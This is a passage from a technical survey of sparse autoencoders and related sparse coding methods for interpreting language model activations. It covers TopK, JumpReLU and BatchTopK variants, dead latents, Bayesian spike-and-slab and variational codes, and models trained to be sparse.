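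2. For these tokens, it compares the λ that switching the latent off would save with the reconstruction error that this would add.
3. It raises θ if the saving is larger on average and lowers θ if the error is larger.

A very narrow window includes so few tokens that the estimates are noisy, while a wide one includes tokens that provide little information about the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues settled on a width of 0.001 for activations scaled to a standard size.

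In tests on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, JumpReLU SAEs gave more faithful reconstructions than Gated SAEs at equal L0 and matched or slightly beat TopK. They also need neither the second reconstruction that Gated SAEs use nor the sorting that TopK uses. But researchers can't set their L0 directly, so they have to train with several values of λ or replace the usual sparsity penalty with one on the distance from a target, λ(L0/target − 1)². *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses a tuner that adjusts the penalty's coefficient during training until L0 reaches the target. Noise in the pre-activations can still push L0 away from the target, according to *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

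JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also have more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do. These latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary. Five people rated 405 latents without knowing which design each came from, and found the three designs about equally readable, so better reconstruction had no visible effect on readability.

### Fixed, shared and variable budgets

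TopK has no sparsity penalty, so training minimises only the reconstruction error. The encoder enforces sparsity by keeping the k largest pre-activations for each token and setting the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues took this rule from Makhzani and Frey and found that it reconstructed activations better than L1 at the same L0, and that the gap grew with dictionary size. TopK also makes experiments easier to compare, because k sets L0 exactly.

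The rule gives every token the same number of latents, which Gao and colleagues call probably suboptimal. A TopK SAE also adapts to the k used in training, so its reconstruction gets worse if a user later allows many more latents. Adding a second error term during training, computed with 4k latents and given an eighth of the weight, removes this problem but makes reconstruction at k slightly less accurate.

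Another drawback is that one latent can switch off another. In the running example, the second latent is on with a pre-activation of 1.2. If a different wording raises the third latent's pre-activation from 0.4 to 1.3, the second switches off even though its own has not changed. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tested whether latents stay on when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. Letting more latents be active did not help rare ones, whose average score fell from 0.645 with k = 32 to 0.497 with k = 128. Dictionary width made almost no difference. An auditor who searches transcripts for a rare latent could therefore miss paraphrases of text that activates it.

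BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, shares the budget across a batch of tokens. With n tokens in the batch, it keeps the n × k largest pre-activations wherever they occur. Here are two tokens with three perpendicular directions:

| Token | Pre-activations | TopK, k = 2 | BatchTopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1.2, 0.4 | 3, 1.2, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
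| B | 2.5, 2.2, 1.9 | 2.5, 2.2, 0 | 2.5, 2.2, 1.9 |
| Total squared error | | 3.77 | 1.60 |

Both rules keep four values, but BatchTopK gives three of them to token B, where they are more useful. With a shared budget, the code for one token depends on which other tokens are in the batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the budget with a fixed threshold, which is the average of the smallest value kept in each of many batches. In the table's batch, the smallest value kept is 1.9.

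One BatchTopK SAE used a single latent for some tokens and more than 80 for others. It used the fewest on the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models tested, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma 2 2B, it also had a smaller reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every setting, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at k = 16. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite this result as a reason not to rank such rules by reconstruction alone. BatchTopK's single threshold also treats values as comparable across latents, so a latent whose values are always small may be switched off in favour of latents with larger values. JumpReLU avoids this by learning a threshold for each latent.

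Other methods choose the number of active latents, k, for each input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) uses a linear probe to score how complex a text is and converts the score into a value of k. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to estimate k. Both depend on a good estimate of complexity before the SAE has decomposed the input. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead allocates a limited number of matches between tokens and latents.

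Top-AFA, from *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025), selects latents so that the length of the vector of latent values matches the length of the activation, without an estimate of complexity or a choice of k. This works if the latents' directions are nearly perpendicular, because the squares of their values then add up to roughly the squared length of the reconstruction. The assumption fails in the eight-latent dictionary at the start, where the two active latents had values 2 and 4. Their squares add up to 20, but the squared length of the reconstruction was only 12 because their directions partly cancelled. On GPT-2, top-AFA matched or beat TopK and BatchTopK.

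### Latents that never come on

Many latents in a large dictionary die during training. The slope of ReLU is zero for negative inputs, so if a latent's pre-activation is negative for every token, the reconstruction error can't change its weights. The L1 penalty pushes latents towards negative pre-activations. Similarly, with TopK, a latent that never ranks among the k largest receives no gradient.

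Dead latents in an SAE, like latents pruned by ARD, are off for every input. ARD prunes a latent when the data do not support it, but an SAE latent may die because of an unlucky initialization. The number of live latents in an SAE is therefore a poor estimate of how many features the model has.

Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not come on in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died. Bricken and colleagues had restarted dead latents with new weights at intervals. Gao and colleagues instead began training with each latent's encoder weights parallel to its dictionary direction, and added an auxiliary loss called AuxK. At each step, AuxK works as follows:

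1. It computes the reconstruction error that the live latents leave, x − x̂.
2. It takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses them to reconstruct that error.
3. It adds the squared error of this second reconstruction to the loss, usually with a weight of 1/32.

In the table above, TopK leaves out 1.9 along the third direction for token B. A dead latent with a large enough pre-activation on that token would receive a gradient that moves its direction towards the missing part, and it might then enter the top k. AuxK adds about 10% to training compute. With both measures, only 7% of the latents in a dictionary of 16 million were dead.

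Chaudhry and colleagues think such measures treat a symptom. They argue that latents die because the best L1 code is unstable when dictionary directions are very similar. If two directions almost coincide, a tiny change in the activation can move most of the value from one latent to the other. The encoder, a single layer of weights followed by a ReLU, is too simple to reproduce these jumps. Their bound on how fast the best code can change is inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the table of dot products between active directions. For two unit-length directions with dot product r, that eigenvalue is 1 − r. It falls from 1 when the directions are perpendicular to 0.01 when r is 0.99, which makes the bound 100 times larger.

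The proposed remedy, the adaptive elastic net, changes the loss in two ways. It adds a small penalty on the squares of the latents, which makes the best code vary more smoothly. It also gives each latent its own L1 penalty weight, based on a running average of that latent's activity. With the paper's settings, a latent that is a hundredth as active as the most active 5% gets ten times the basic weight.

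Synthetic data support the link between similar directions and dead latents. When the true directions were independent, every method worked reasonably well. When they shared a large common component, TopK lost 97.7% of its latents at an L0 of 16, and the adaptive elastic net lost 40.9%. Chaudhry and colleagues then trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B:

| L0 | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, elastic net | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, elastic net |
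|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| About 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| About 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

The new method keeps more latents alive but reconstructs much less of the activation. The comparison also puts TopK at a disadvantage, because Chaudhry and colleagues trained every model without AuxK or restarts. Gao and colleagues' figure of 7% dead latents came from a dictionary more than 100 times as wide, trained with AuxK on 100 times as many tokens. Even without AuxK or restarts, TopK had fewer dead latents than the elastic net on Pythia 70M at an L0 of about 16 (2.3% against 6.6%).

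It is also unclear why the method works. Chaudhry and colleagues at one point credit its success to heavier penalties on very active latents, but their formula gives those latents the lightest L1 penalties. They also leave open whether a person can read the latents that the method rescues.

### From thousands of latents to millions

Dictionaries grew quickly once these methods made training reliable. Gao and colleagues report that in 2024, a year after Bricken and colleagues' work, Anthropic fitted 34 million latents to Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only 12 million were alive. Gao and colleagues trained their own dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens.

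Widening the dictionary reduces the reconstruction error slowly. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error on GPT-4 activations, expressed as a share of the variance. With 32 active latents, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 for a dictionary of 131,072 latents and 0.30 for one of 16 million, and it never goes below about 0.20 however wide the dictionary is. Larger language models also need wider dictionaries to reach the same error.

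How good such a reconstruction looks depends heavily on how it is measured. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of their largest SAE, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a common metric that compares the damage to GPT-4's predictions with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero. Setting it to zero is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

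Google DeepMind concentrated on dictionaries that other researchers could use. The JumpReLU SAEs in *Gemma Scope* (2024) cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and selected layers of the 27B model. The company later released Gemma Scope 2, and other groups released LlamaScope and Qwen-Scope for other open model families. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar collection from Alibaba, for Qwen3 models trained to follow instructions, in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, and promise to publish the weights.

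The millions in that title are a total over many dictionaries. For Qwen3-1.7B, each dictionary has about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with an L0 of 80 or 160. The SAEs read each of the model's 28 layers at three points, so one dictionary of each width at every point adds up to about 6.9 million latents. Many of these may describe the same feature at neighbouring layers. Raising L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed the share of variance explained but generally preserved the model's predictions better. On the outputs of the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the wider dictionaries preserved the model's predictions less consistently across layers than the narrower ones.

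## Do Bayesian sparse codes work on language model activations?

The L1 penalty in an SAE corresponds to a Laplace prior, which puts no probability on the exact value zero. A spike-and-slab prior puts some probability there, so a Bayesian method that uses it can calculate how likely each latent is to be on for a given input. This is the usual Bayesian way to get adaptive sparsity, but researchers developed it mainly on images. On language model activations, they have tried VAE variants with a Gaussian prior, and one beat ordinary SAEs while another failed badly.

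### A prior with some probability at zero

The spike-and-slab prior for a latent z is

p(z) = π N(z; m, v) + (1 − π) δ(z).

With probability π, the latent is on and its value is drawn from the slab, a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. Otherwise it is exactly zero, which is the spike δ(z). Sheikh, Shelton and Lücke (2012), in *A Truncated EM Approach for Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*, compare such a latent to a piano key, which is either pressed or not and can sound loud or soft when pressed.

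The spike-and-slab prior has separate settings for how often a latent is on (π) and how large it is when on (the slab). Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding for Unsupervised Feature Discovery*, saw this as its main advantage over an L1 penalty. Raising an L1 penalty switches more latents off but also shrinks the ones that stay on, whereas lowering π makes latents rarer without changing the slab.

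For a latent whose direction is perpendicular to all the others, Bayes' rule gives the probability of being on directly. Let a be the activation's extent along that direction, s² the noise variance, and m zero. The odds that the latent is on are

π/(1 − π) × √(s²/(v + s²)) × exp[½a²(1/s² − 1/(v + s²))].

Take the earlier example of a direction along which activations are 4 for the 1% of tokens in French and 0 for the rest. With a noise variance of 0.25, the pruning rule for the simplest VAE switched this latent off for every token. A spike-and-slab prior with π = 0.01 and v = 16 gives these results:

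| Extent a | Probability that the latent is on | Best estimate of its value if on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.48 |
| 2 | 77% | 1.97 |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 3.94 |

The latent now survives. Compared with a model that lacks it, the prior raises the log-probability of each French token by about 25 nats and lowers that of every other token by about 0.009. It shrinks a value of 4 only to 3.94. At a = 2, an SAE would show the latent as on or off, while the Bayesian calculation also shows how uncertain it is whether the latent is on.

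### Too many patterns to check

When directions overlap, the probability that one latent is on depends on which others are on, so an exact calculation has to consider every pattern of on and off. Eight latents have 256 patterns, and 4,096 latents have more than 10^1,200. Sheikh and colleagues show that each pattern is easy to calculate when the slab and the noise are both bell curves, so the only obstacle is the number of patterns. A Laplace prior avoids this obstacle because the resulting distribution over codes has a single peak, which a simple search can find. With a spike-and-slab prior, the number of peaks can grow exponentially with the number of latents.

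Goodfellow and colleagues approximated the answer by treating the latents as independent once the data are known. For each input, their method works as follows:

1. It starts every latent at its prior probability of being on and its prior mean.
2. For each latent, it subtracts from the data what the other latents would contribute at their current probabilities and values.
3. It uses the remainder to update the latent's value and its probability of being on, moving only part of the way to avoid overshooting.
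4. It repeats the last two steps until the numbers settle.

Latents with similar directions compete in the second step, because whatever one explains is no longer left for the others to explain. In a model with 1,600 latents, fitted to small patches of photographs, a latent's final probability of being on was below 1% in about 92% of cases. The researchers judged the code by how well it helped a classifier recognise ten kinds of object. The classifier reached 78.3% accuracy, which they considered roughly equivalent to the 78.8% reached with ordinary sparse coding. The method also won a 2011 competition on learning from few labelled pictures, but none of these results tested whether a person could read the latents.

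The independence assumption can cause errors when two latents have almost the same direction. If an activation lies along that direction, probably exactly one of the latents is on, but the data don't show which. A method that gives each an independent 50% chance of being on also gives a 25% chance that both are on and a 25% chance that both are off. It can avoid this only by treating one latent as certainly on and the other as certainly off. Sheikh and colleagues warn that, in tasks such as separating mixed sounds, the assumption can bias the learned directions towards being perpendicular. This bias would matter for language models if they store features in superposition, because the true directions would then not all be perpendicular.

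Sheikh and colleagues instead kept the dependence between latents and considered only the most probable patterns. If at most two of eight latents are likely to be on, for example, there are 37 patterns to check instead of 256. Their method separated mixed signals better than a method that assumed independence. It also removed noise from images better, and on that task the other method stopped improving as the number of latents grew.

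### An encoder that outputs probabilities

These methods run a new round of calculations for every input, which is slow on large datasets. In *Variational Sparse Coding*, Tonolini, Jensen and Murray-Smith (2019) trained an encoder to infer the latents in one pass. For each input, the encoder outputs every latent's mean μ, its variance σ², and the probability γ that it is on.

If the prior has probability α of being on and a slab with mean 0 and variance 1, the KL term for one latent is

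γ × ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1) + γ ln(γ/α) + (1 − γ) ln[(1 − γ)/(1 − α)].

The first part is the plain VAE's penalty, multiplied by the probability that the latent is on. The rest measures how far that probability is from the prior's. With α = 0.01, a latent that is certainly on with mean 1 and variance 0.01 adds about 6.9 nats, of which 2.3 come from its value and 4.6 from being on. A latent that is certainly off adds 0.01 nats, and the decoder receives an exact zero from it instead of noise. A latent can therefore be useful for a few inputs without disturbing the rest. Tonolini and colleagues use a more flexible prior. They train a set of artificial inputs along with the network. For each real input, a classifier picks one of these, and the encoder's output for it serves as the prior. A separate penalty keeps the average probability of being on close to α.

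Training such a network is difficult for two reasons. First, a random choice between on and off has no gradient, so Tonolini and colleagues replace it during training with a smooth approximation that can take values in between. Second, a low α can bring back fixed sparsity, with some latents off for almost every input and the rest carrying most of the information. To prevent this, they begin training with every slab fixed at mean 0 and variance 1. Only the pattern of on and off can then carry information, so the network has to use different patterns for different inputs. They then gradually free the means and variances. They report that the latents matched the true factors much better than those of standard VAE methods on data in which objects had different combinations of attributes and the number of attributes was unknown.

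The smooth approximation has a setting that trades random error in the gradients against systematic error. Fallah and Rozell (2022), in *Variational Sparse Coding with Learned Thresholding*, avoid the approximation. They draw a value from a Laplace distribution with centre μ and scale b, set it to zero if it lies within λ of μ, and otherwise move it λ closer to μ. They prove that the result exactly follows a spike-and-slab distribution in which the latent is on with probability exp(−λ/b). For example, if λ is 2.3b, the latent is on 10% of the time. During training, they skip the threshold when calculating gradients.

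In this scheme, the probability that a latent is on doesn't depend on μ. With a fixed λ, a latent comes on reliably only if b is large, which makes its value noisy. Fallah and Rozell also offer a version that learns λ from the input, which can avoid the problem by making both λ and b small. In tests on small image patches, they report better performance and more accurate gradients than with other sparse distributions. Their other experiments used pictures of clothing and faces.

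### Sparse codes for sentences

Prokhorov, Li and colleagues made an early test on text in *Learning Sparse Sentence Encoding without Supervision* (2020). They trained VAEs to compress a sentence into 32 or 768 latents and rebuild it word by word. Each code describes a whole sentence, whereas the SAE codes in the previous section each describe the activation for one token. The encoder produces a distribution over each latent's probability of being off, and the prior on that probability has two settings that control the overall sparsity.

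Sparsity was measured with the Hoyer score, which is 0 if all the latents have the same size and 1 if only one is non-zero. An earlier sparse VAE that had worked on images did not reach a steady level of sparsity on text, whatever its settings. The new model reached a steady level, which its two settings reliably controlled.

Prokhorov and colleagues tested what the codes retained by training classifiers on them to identify a text's topic or a review's star rating. With 768 latents, sparse and dense codes gave almost the same accuracy. With 32 latents, the new model's sparse codes did slightly worse on the reviews. They also tried BERT, a pretrained language model, as the encoder. This helped on only one of the three datasets, and a classifier trained directly on BERT's output did better on that dataset.

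The pattern of on and off latents carried some of the sentences' meaning. Prokhorov and colleagues averaged the patterns across the sentences in each class. With 32 latents, the averages differed between topics but hardly at all between star ratings, while with 768 they differed between ratings too. Vocabulary also differed more between topics than between ratings, which suggests that a small code keeps only the strongest regularities in the words. This evidence concerns groups of latents, and a class can have a distinctive pattern even if no single latent in it has a meaning that a person could put into words.

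### A gate that cancels the noise

Lu and colleagues propose VAEase in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*. It gets adaptive sparsity without a spike by cancelling the noise from latents that are off. This noise pushes a plain VAE towards fixed sparsity. With a linear decoder, a latent with standard deviation σ and a direction of length ‖w‖ adds σ²‖w‖² to the expected squared error, so 270 off latents (σ = 1) with directions of length one add 270. A plain VAE can remove this error only by shrinking those directions to zero.

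Lu and colleagues therefore multiply each latent by a gate before it reaches the decoder:

z̃ = (1 − σ) × z.

A latent that is off has σ = 1, so the gate and its output are zero. A latent that is on has a small σ and passes almost unchanged. With μ = 4 and σ = 0.1, the decoder receives 3.6 on average, and a slightly longer direction makes up for the lost tenth. The noise that reaches the decoder has standard deviation σ(1 − σ), which is 0.09 in this example and zero when the latent is off. Turning a latent off doesn't require shrinking its direction, so it can be off for one token and on for the next.

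The gate adds no parameters to the VAE, and the loss has no sparsity penalty to tune. Giving the decoder σ as an extra input would be simpler, but the decoder could then ignore z and get all its information from σ. A more complex decoder in a plain VAE could learn to use some latents as signals for which others are on, but it could equally memorise the training data.

Lu and colleagues prove a theorem about data that lie on several low-dimensional surfaces. They assume that the surfaces' dimensions add up to no more than the number of latents, and that the encoder and decoder vary smoothly enough. As the decoder's noise variance approaches zero, the best possible VAEase solution reconstructs the data almost perfectly and, for nearly every point, uses exactly as many active latents as that point's surface has dimensions. On some datasets, a plain VAE can't achieve this.

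The theorem determines how many latents are active but not what they mean. If French text about dogs varies in its formality and in the size of the dog, one solution might use a separate latent for each property, while another might use two latents that each mix both. Both solutions would have the right number of latents. The theorem also applies only to the best possible solution, which training may not find. Lu and colleagues offer some reassurance for a simple decoder with fixed perpendicular directions and adjustable lengths. For a single data point, the VAEase loss with this decoder has one minimum, while an SAE's loss can have up to 2^d, where d is the number of entries in the data point.

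They tested the count on artificial data with known dimensions. To separate active latents from inactive ones, they averaged each latent's σ (for VAEs) or size (for SAEs) over each surface. They then chose the cut-off that made the values within each side as similar as possible.

| Model | Active latents, three flat surfaces (true dimensions 4, 4, 4) | Active latents, four curved surfaces (true dimensions 5, 5, 10, 10) |
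|---|---|---|
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |
| Plain VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 17, 21, 20, 19 |
| TopK SAE | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 |

VAEase came within one of the true number every time. The plain VAE used 13 latents on every flat surface, close to the 12 that all three surfaces need together, as expected under fixed sparsity. TopK kept only four latents for each point on the flat surfaces, but different points on the same surface used different latents, so averaging over a surface made more than four look active.

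### Fewer latents and less error on Pythia

Lu and colleagues then collected about 2.1 million activations from a middle layer of a small Pythia model, using text from literature, academic papers and the web. Each activation has 512 entries. They trained all the models with linear decoders and 300 latents:

| Model | Average number of active latents | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 38.2 | 46.2 |
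| SAE with logarithmic penalty | 58.2 | 45.1 |
| TopK SAE | 30.0 | 45.1 |
| Plain VAE | 87.9 | 48.0 |
| VAEase | 22.5 | 39.5 |

VAEase used a quarter fewer latents than TopK, and its error was 12% lower. On 768-number summaries of restaurant and business reviews, a second kind of language data, it used 16.7 active latents against 30 for TopK and again had lower error. These results favour the gate, because using fewer latents usually makes reconstruction worse.

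But the dictionary had only 300 latents, fewer than the activation's 512 entries, whereas dictionaries for language models usually have several times more latents than entries. It can't represent more than 300 features, so the experiment doesn't show how VAEase would handle superposition. Lu and colleagues also did not check how much the reconstructions disturb the language model's predictions.

The count of active latents also depends on the cut-off. A latent with a small non-zero value may count as inactive, so the count is not strictly L0. An inactive latent with σ = 0.9 would still pass a tenth of its value to the decoder, and many such latents could add up. Lu and colleagues tested for this on pictures of clothing by removing latents one at a time. The error stayed flat until they reached the active ones. They mention similar results on their other datasets but don't show them.

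A low count also doesn't prove that the code is adaptive. Lu and colleagues compared which latents were active in different pictures within each of two image collections. Two pictures of different digits differed by about half a latent on average, out of about 16, so the code was close to fixed sparsity. Pictures of different kinds of clothing differed by 2.1 latents out of about 12, and pictures of the same kind by 0.7. The comparison covers only images, and Pythia's tokens may well vary more.

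Lu and colleagues chose language model activations as a demanding test of their method and say that explaining the model was well outside their scope. They reason that fewer active latents are easier to explain, but they did not interpret any of the 300 latents.

### Noise before the selection

*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, by Baker and Li, combines the VAE and the TopK SAE more directly. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent, the network samples a value for each, and TopK keeps the k largest by magnitude. The idea was that noise limits how much information a latent can carry. If the latent's mean varies between tokens with variance V and the noise has variance σ², the limit is ½ ln(1 + V/σ²) nats. Latents that differ only slightly would then become hard to distinguish, and the dictionary would move towards more general ones.

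Public implementations of this design fix the variance at 1 and do not draw random values. The KL term then reduces to ½‖μ‖², half the sum of the squared means, which makes the model a TopK SAE with an L2 penalty. Baker and Li confirmed this by training each version 13 times with different random starting points. The two versions gave different results at first, entirely because of five differences in the code, such as how it set the initial weights. Once these matched, the share of variance explained differed by only 0.0003, too little to distinguish from chance.

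The L2 penalty also does not favour general latents. The penalty is 8 for one latent with value 4, but 4 in total for two latents with the same direction and value 2 each, so it favours splitting a latent. It does make the SAE use its latents more evenly. A plain TopK SAE selected three quarters of its latents less than a tenth as often as it would if it selected them all equally often. With the penalty, it selected almost none that rarely, but the share of variance explained fell from 0.900 to 0.846.

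Baker and Li found that reconstruction got much worse when they let the encoder learn its variance and draw random values. They tested this on a one-layer language model, with 2,048 latents and k = 256. The share of variance explained fell from 0.900 to 0.329 with a very small weight on the KL term, and to zero with a weight of 0.01. Removing the KL term raised it only from 0.329 to 0.351, so the drop to 0.329 came almost entirely from the noise rather than the prior.

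TopK is sensitive to noise because many latents have nearly equal values around the cut-off. In a trained SAE, the typical gap between the last latent kept and the first one dropped was 0.0001, while the smallest noise the design allows is about 0.05. For example, if TopK keeps one of two latents with means 3.0 and 2.9, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 0.2, it keeps the one with the smaller mean about 36% of the time.

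Baker and Li measured this instability by running the same token through the encoder twice. The Jaccard score divides the number of latents selected both times by the number selected at least once, so identical selections score 1. Two random selections of 256 latents out of 2,048 would share about 32 and score 0.067. The table shows how the scores changed with the amount of noise at the start of training, for TopK and for JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold.

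| Initial noise σ | Variance explained, TopK | Jaccard, TopK | L0, JumpReLU (target 256) | Variance explained, JumpReLU | Jaccard, JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 1 | 270 | 0.921 | 1 |
| 0.050 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 270 | 0.785 | 0.709 |
| 0.082 | 0.720 | 0.262 | 269 | 0.771 | 0.722 |
| 0.135 | 0.611 | 0.169 | 268 | 0.707 | 0.719 |
| 0.223 | 0.471 | 0.109 | 331 | 0.635 | 0.553 |
| 0.368 | 0.351 | 0.086 | 203 | 0.467 | 0.320 |
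| 0.607 | 0.252 | 0.075 | 122 | 0.340 | 0.263 |

With TopK, two readings of one token shared only about 36 of their 256 latents at the highest noise level and about 116 at the lowest. An auditor who read the code twice would get two largely different descriptions of the same state. BatchTopK, which shares its budget across tokens, was no more stable. JumpReLU kept most of its selected latents at low noise but reconstructed activations less well than without noise, and at high noise it missed its sparsity target.

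An auditor could get the same answer every time by reading the means instead of the random draws, but training had fitted the dictionary to noisy selections. In one model that Baker and Li examined, only 29% of the selected latents were among the 256 with the largest means, and 24% had a mean of zero, so noise alone had selected them.

These results come from one small model, one layer, one dictionary size and one level of sparsity. The L0 of 256 is also higher than that of most SAEs described so far. A smaller k might widen the gap at the cut-off and make the selection more stable, but the experiments did not test this.

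### Why one design worked and the other failed

The two results probably differ because the noise enters at different points. Baker and Li's model adds noise before it selects which latents to keep, so the selection is partly random. In VAEase, the encoder calculates σ directly from the activation, and σ determines the gate, so two passes over the same token give the same σ and the same active latents. The values of those latents vary slightly between passes, because σ is small for an active latent.

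This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it directly. Neither paper compares the two designs on the same activations, and the experiments also differ in the language model, the number of latents and the number active at once. A fair test would add the gate to a dictionary of 2,048 latents, or apply the TopK model's noise after the selection instead of before it.

Baker and Li suggest other remedies. One is to make the on-off decision itself random and train on the average result, as some existing methods for discrete choices do. Another is a spike-and-slab prior. In Tonolini and colleagues' version, the decision is also random, but the encoder can output a probability close to 0 or 1 when the evidence is clear, so the selection then hardly changes between passes. Their experiments did not include language model activations.

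None of these studies tested whether people can read the latents of a Bayesian code fitted to a language model's activations. Baker and Li ran two automated benchmarks of how well latents separate concepts, on one variational SAE with fixed variance and one TopK SAE. After they accounted for the number of live latents, the variational SAE did better on one benchmark and worse on the other. They also cite an audit by David Chanin that recommends against using either benchmark. The Bayesian dictionaries are also small, with 300 latents in VAEase and 2,048 in the noisy TopK model, while the largest deterministic dictionaries have millions.

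## Can a model be trained so that its own features are sparse?

An SAE is a separate network trained to reconstruct a finished model's activations, which it never does exactly. An auditor who reads the SAE's latents has to trust that reconstruction. If developers made the model sparse during training, an auditor could read the model's own units.

A model can be trained to have sparse activations or sparse weights. With sparse activations, most neurons are zero for any one token, as most latents in an SAE are. With sparse weights, most connections between neurons are zero for every token. Neither kind of sparsity implies the other. A neuron that activates on one token in a thousand may still combine thousands of inputs, which makes it hard to work out why it activated, while a neuron with three inputs is easy to trace but may activate on every token.

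### A layer with almost everything off

*SPARLING* (Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama, 2023) constrained one layer of a network to have extremely sparse activations. In one task, the network receives a picture of 100 × 100 pixels with three to six digits in a rough circle, and has to list the digits anticlockwise, starting from the smallest. The training labels give the correct list but not the position or shape of any digit. The first part of the network processes windows of 17 × 17 pixels and outputs ten numbers for each position, 100,000 in all. The second part receives only those numbers. If each of the ten came to represent a different digit, an average picture would produce about 4.5 non-zero numbers out of the 100,000.

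The sparse layer applies soft thresholding, ReLU(z − t), but sets the threshold t using a target density (the share of pre-activations that should exceed t) instead of an L1 penalty. For each batch, the method finds the value q that has the target share of pre-activations above it, then moves t a tenth of the way toward q, to 0.9t + 0.1q.

A network that starts with such a low density gets too little signal to learn from. Gupta and colleagues therefore start with a high density and check the network's accuracy every 200,000 pictures. If it is above a target, they cut the density by a quarter and make that accuracy the new target. The target then falls by two percentage points per 200,000 pictures, so the network can lose a little accuracy with each cut. Going from a density of 1 to 0.000045 takes about 35 cuts.

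They also prove that, under certain conditions, a network with the right density and a low error on the final answer must recover the true intermediate variables, apart from small shifts in position and a reordering of the channels. The variables must be well separated, the appearance of each must not depend on how they are arranged, and changing one must change the answer often enough. Guarantees that a sparse code recovers the right variables are rare, and the experiments mostly agree with this one. On the digit pictures and on recordings of spoken digits, the rates of missed, spurious and confused digits all averaged below 10%. When the density was two or three times higher, the network often confused different digits or symbols.

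The network missed many fraction bars, brackets and plus signs in pictures of mathematical formulas because it could infer the answer without them. The sparse networks also made more errors on the final answer than ordinary ones, but most of that gap closed when Gupta and colleagues froze the first part, removed the sparse layer and retrained the second part.

The guarantee is hard to apply to language models, where nobody knows the right density and the features may not be separate or local. Gupta and colleagues tested the method on one task that violates their assumptions, predicting how cells splice RNA. The method did much better than chance but could not locate the intermediate variables precisely.

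### A language model with eight neurons on per layer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built sparse activations into the MLP layers of a small language model trained on children's stories. These layers process each token separately. Each of the model's five MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, and a TopK rule keeps only the eight largest values for each token.

In a readability test, GPT-4o-mini described a neuron from the text that activated it most, then used the description to pick out which of 20 new passages activated it. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, against 60.5% for a dense model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would score 50%. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 66.7%, so the gain came mainly from sparsity rather than width.

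The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense one to predict text equally well. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that cutting active neurons from 64 to 8 required layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss.

The model can also be used to test SAEs directly, because its neurons are a known answer to compare against. The researchers trained an SAE on the output of one MLP layer, with the correct number of latents and the correct L0. They compared the direction that each neuron writes with the closest direction in the SAE's dictionary. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.465. A transcoder, a sparse network that predicts a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Neither the SAE nor the transcoder fully recovered the neurons' directions in this small model.

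### Setting most weights to zero

A team at OpenAI, again led by Leo Gao, made the connections sparse in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). They trained small language models on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at the start and gradually reduced the number, reaching the final level about halfway through training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Activations were also mildly sparse, with about a quarter of the values non-zero at each point.

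To test whether sparse weights made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, a set of units and the connections between them, that could do the task alone. They trained a mask to switch units on or off, minimising a combination of the task error and the number of units kept. They fixed each deleted unit at its average value over the training data. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token.

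Circuits in the sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit from the full sparse model made the model much worse at the circuit's task.

One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 units and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. An early MLP layer computes two numbers for each token. One is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
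2. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second number to the end of the string, where its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

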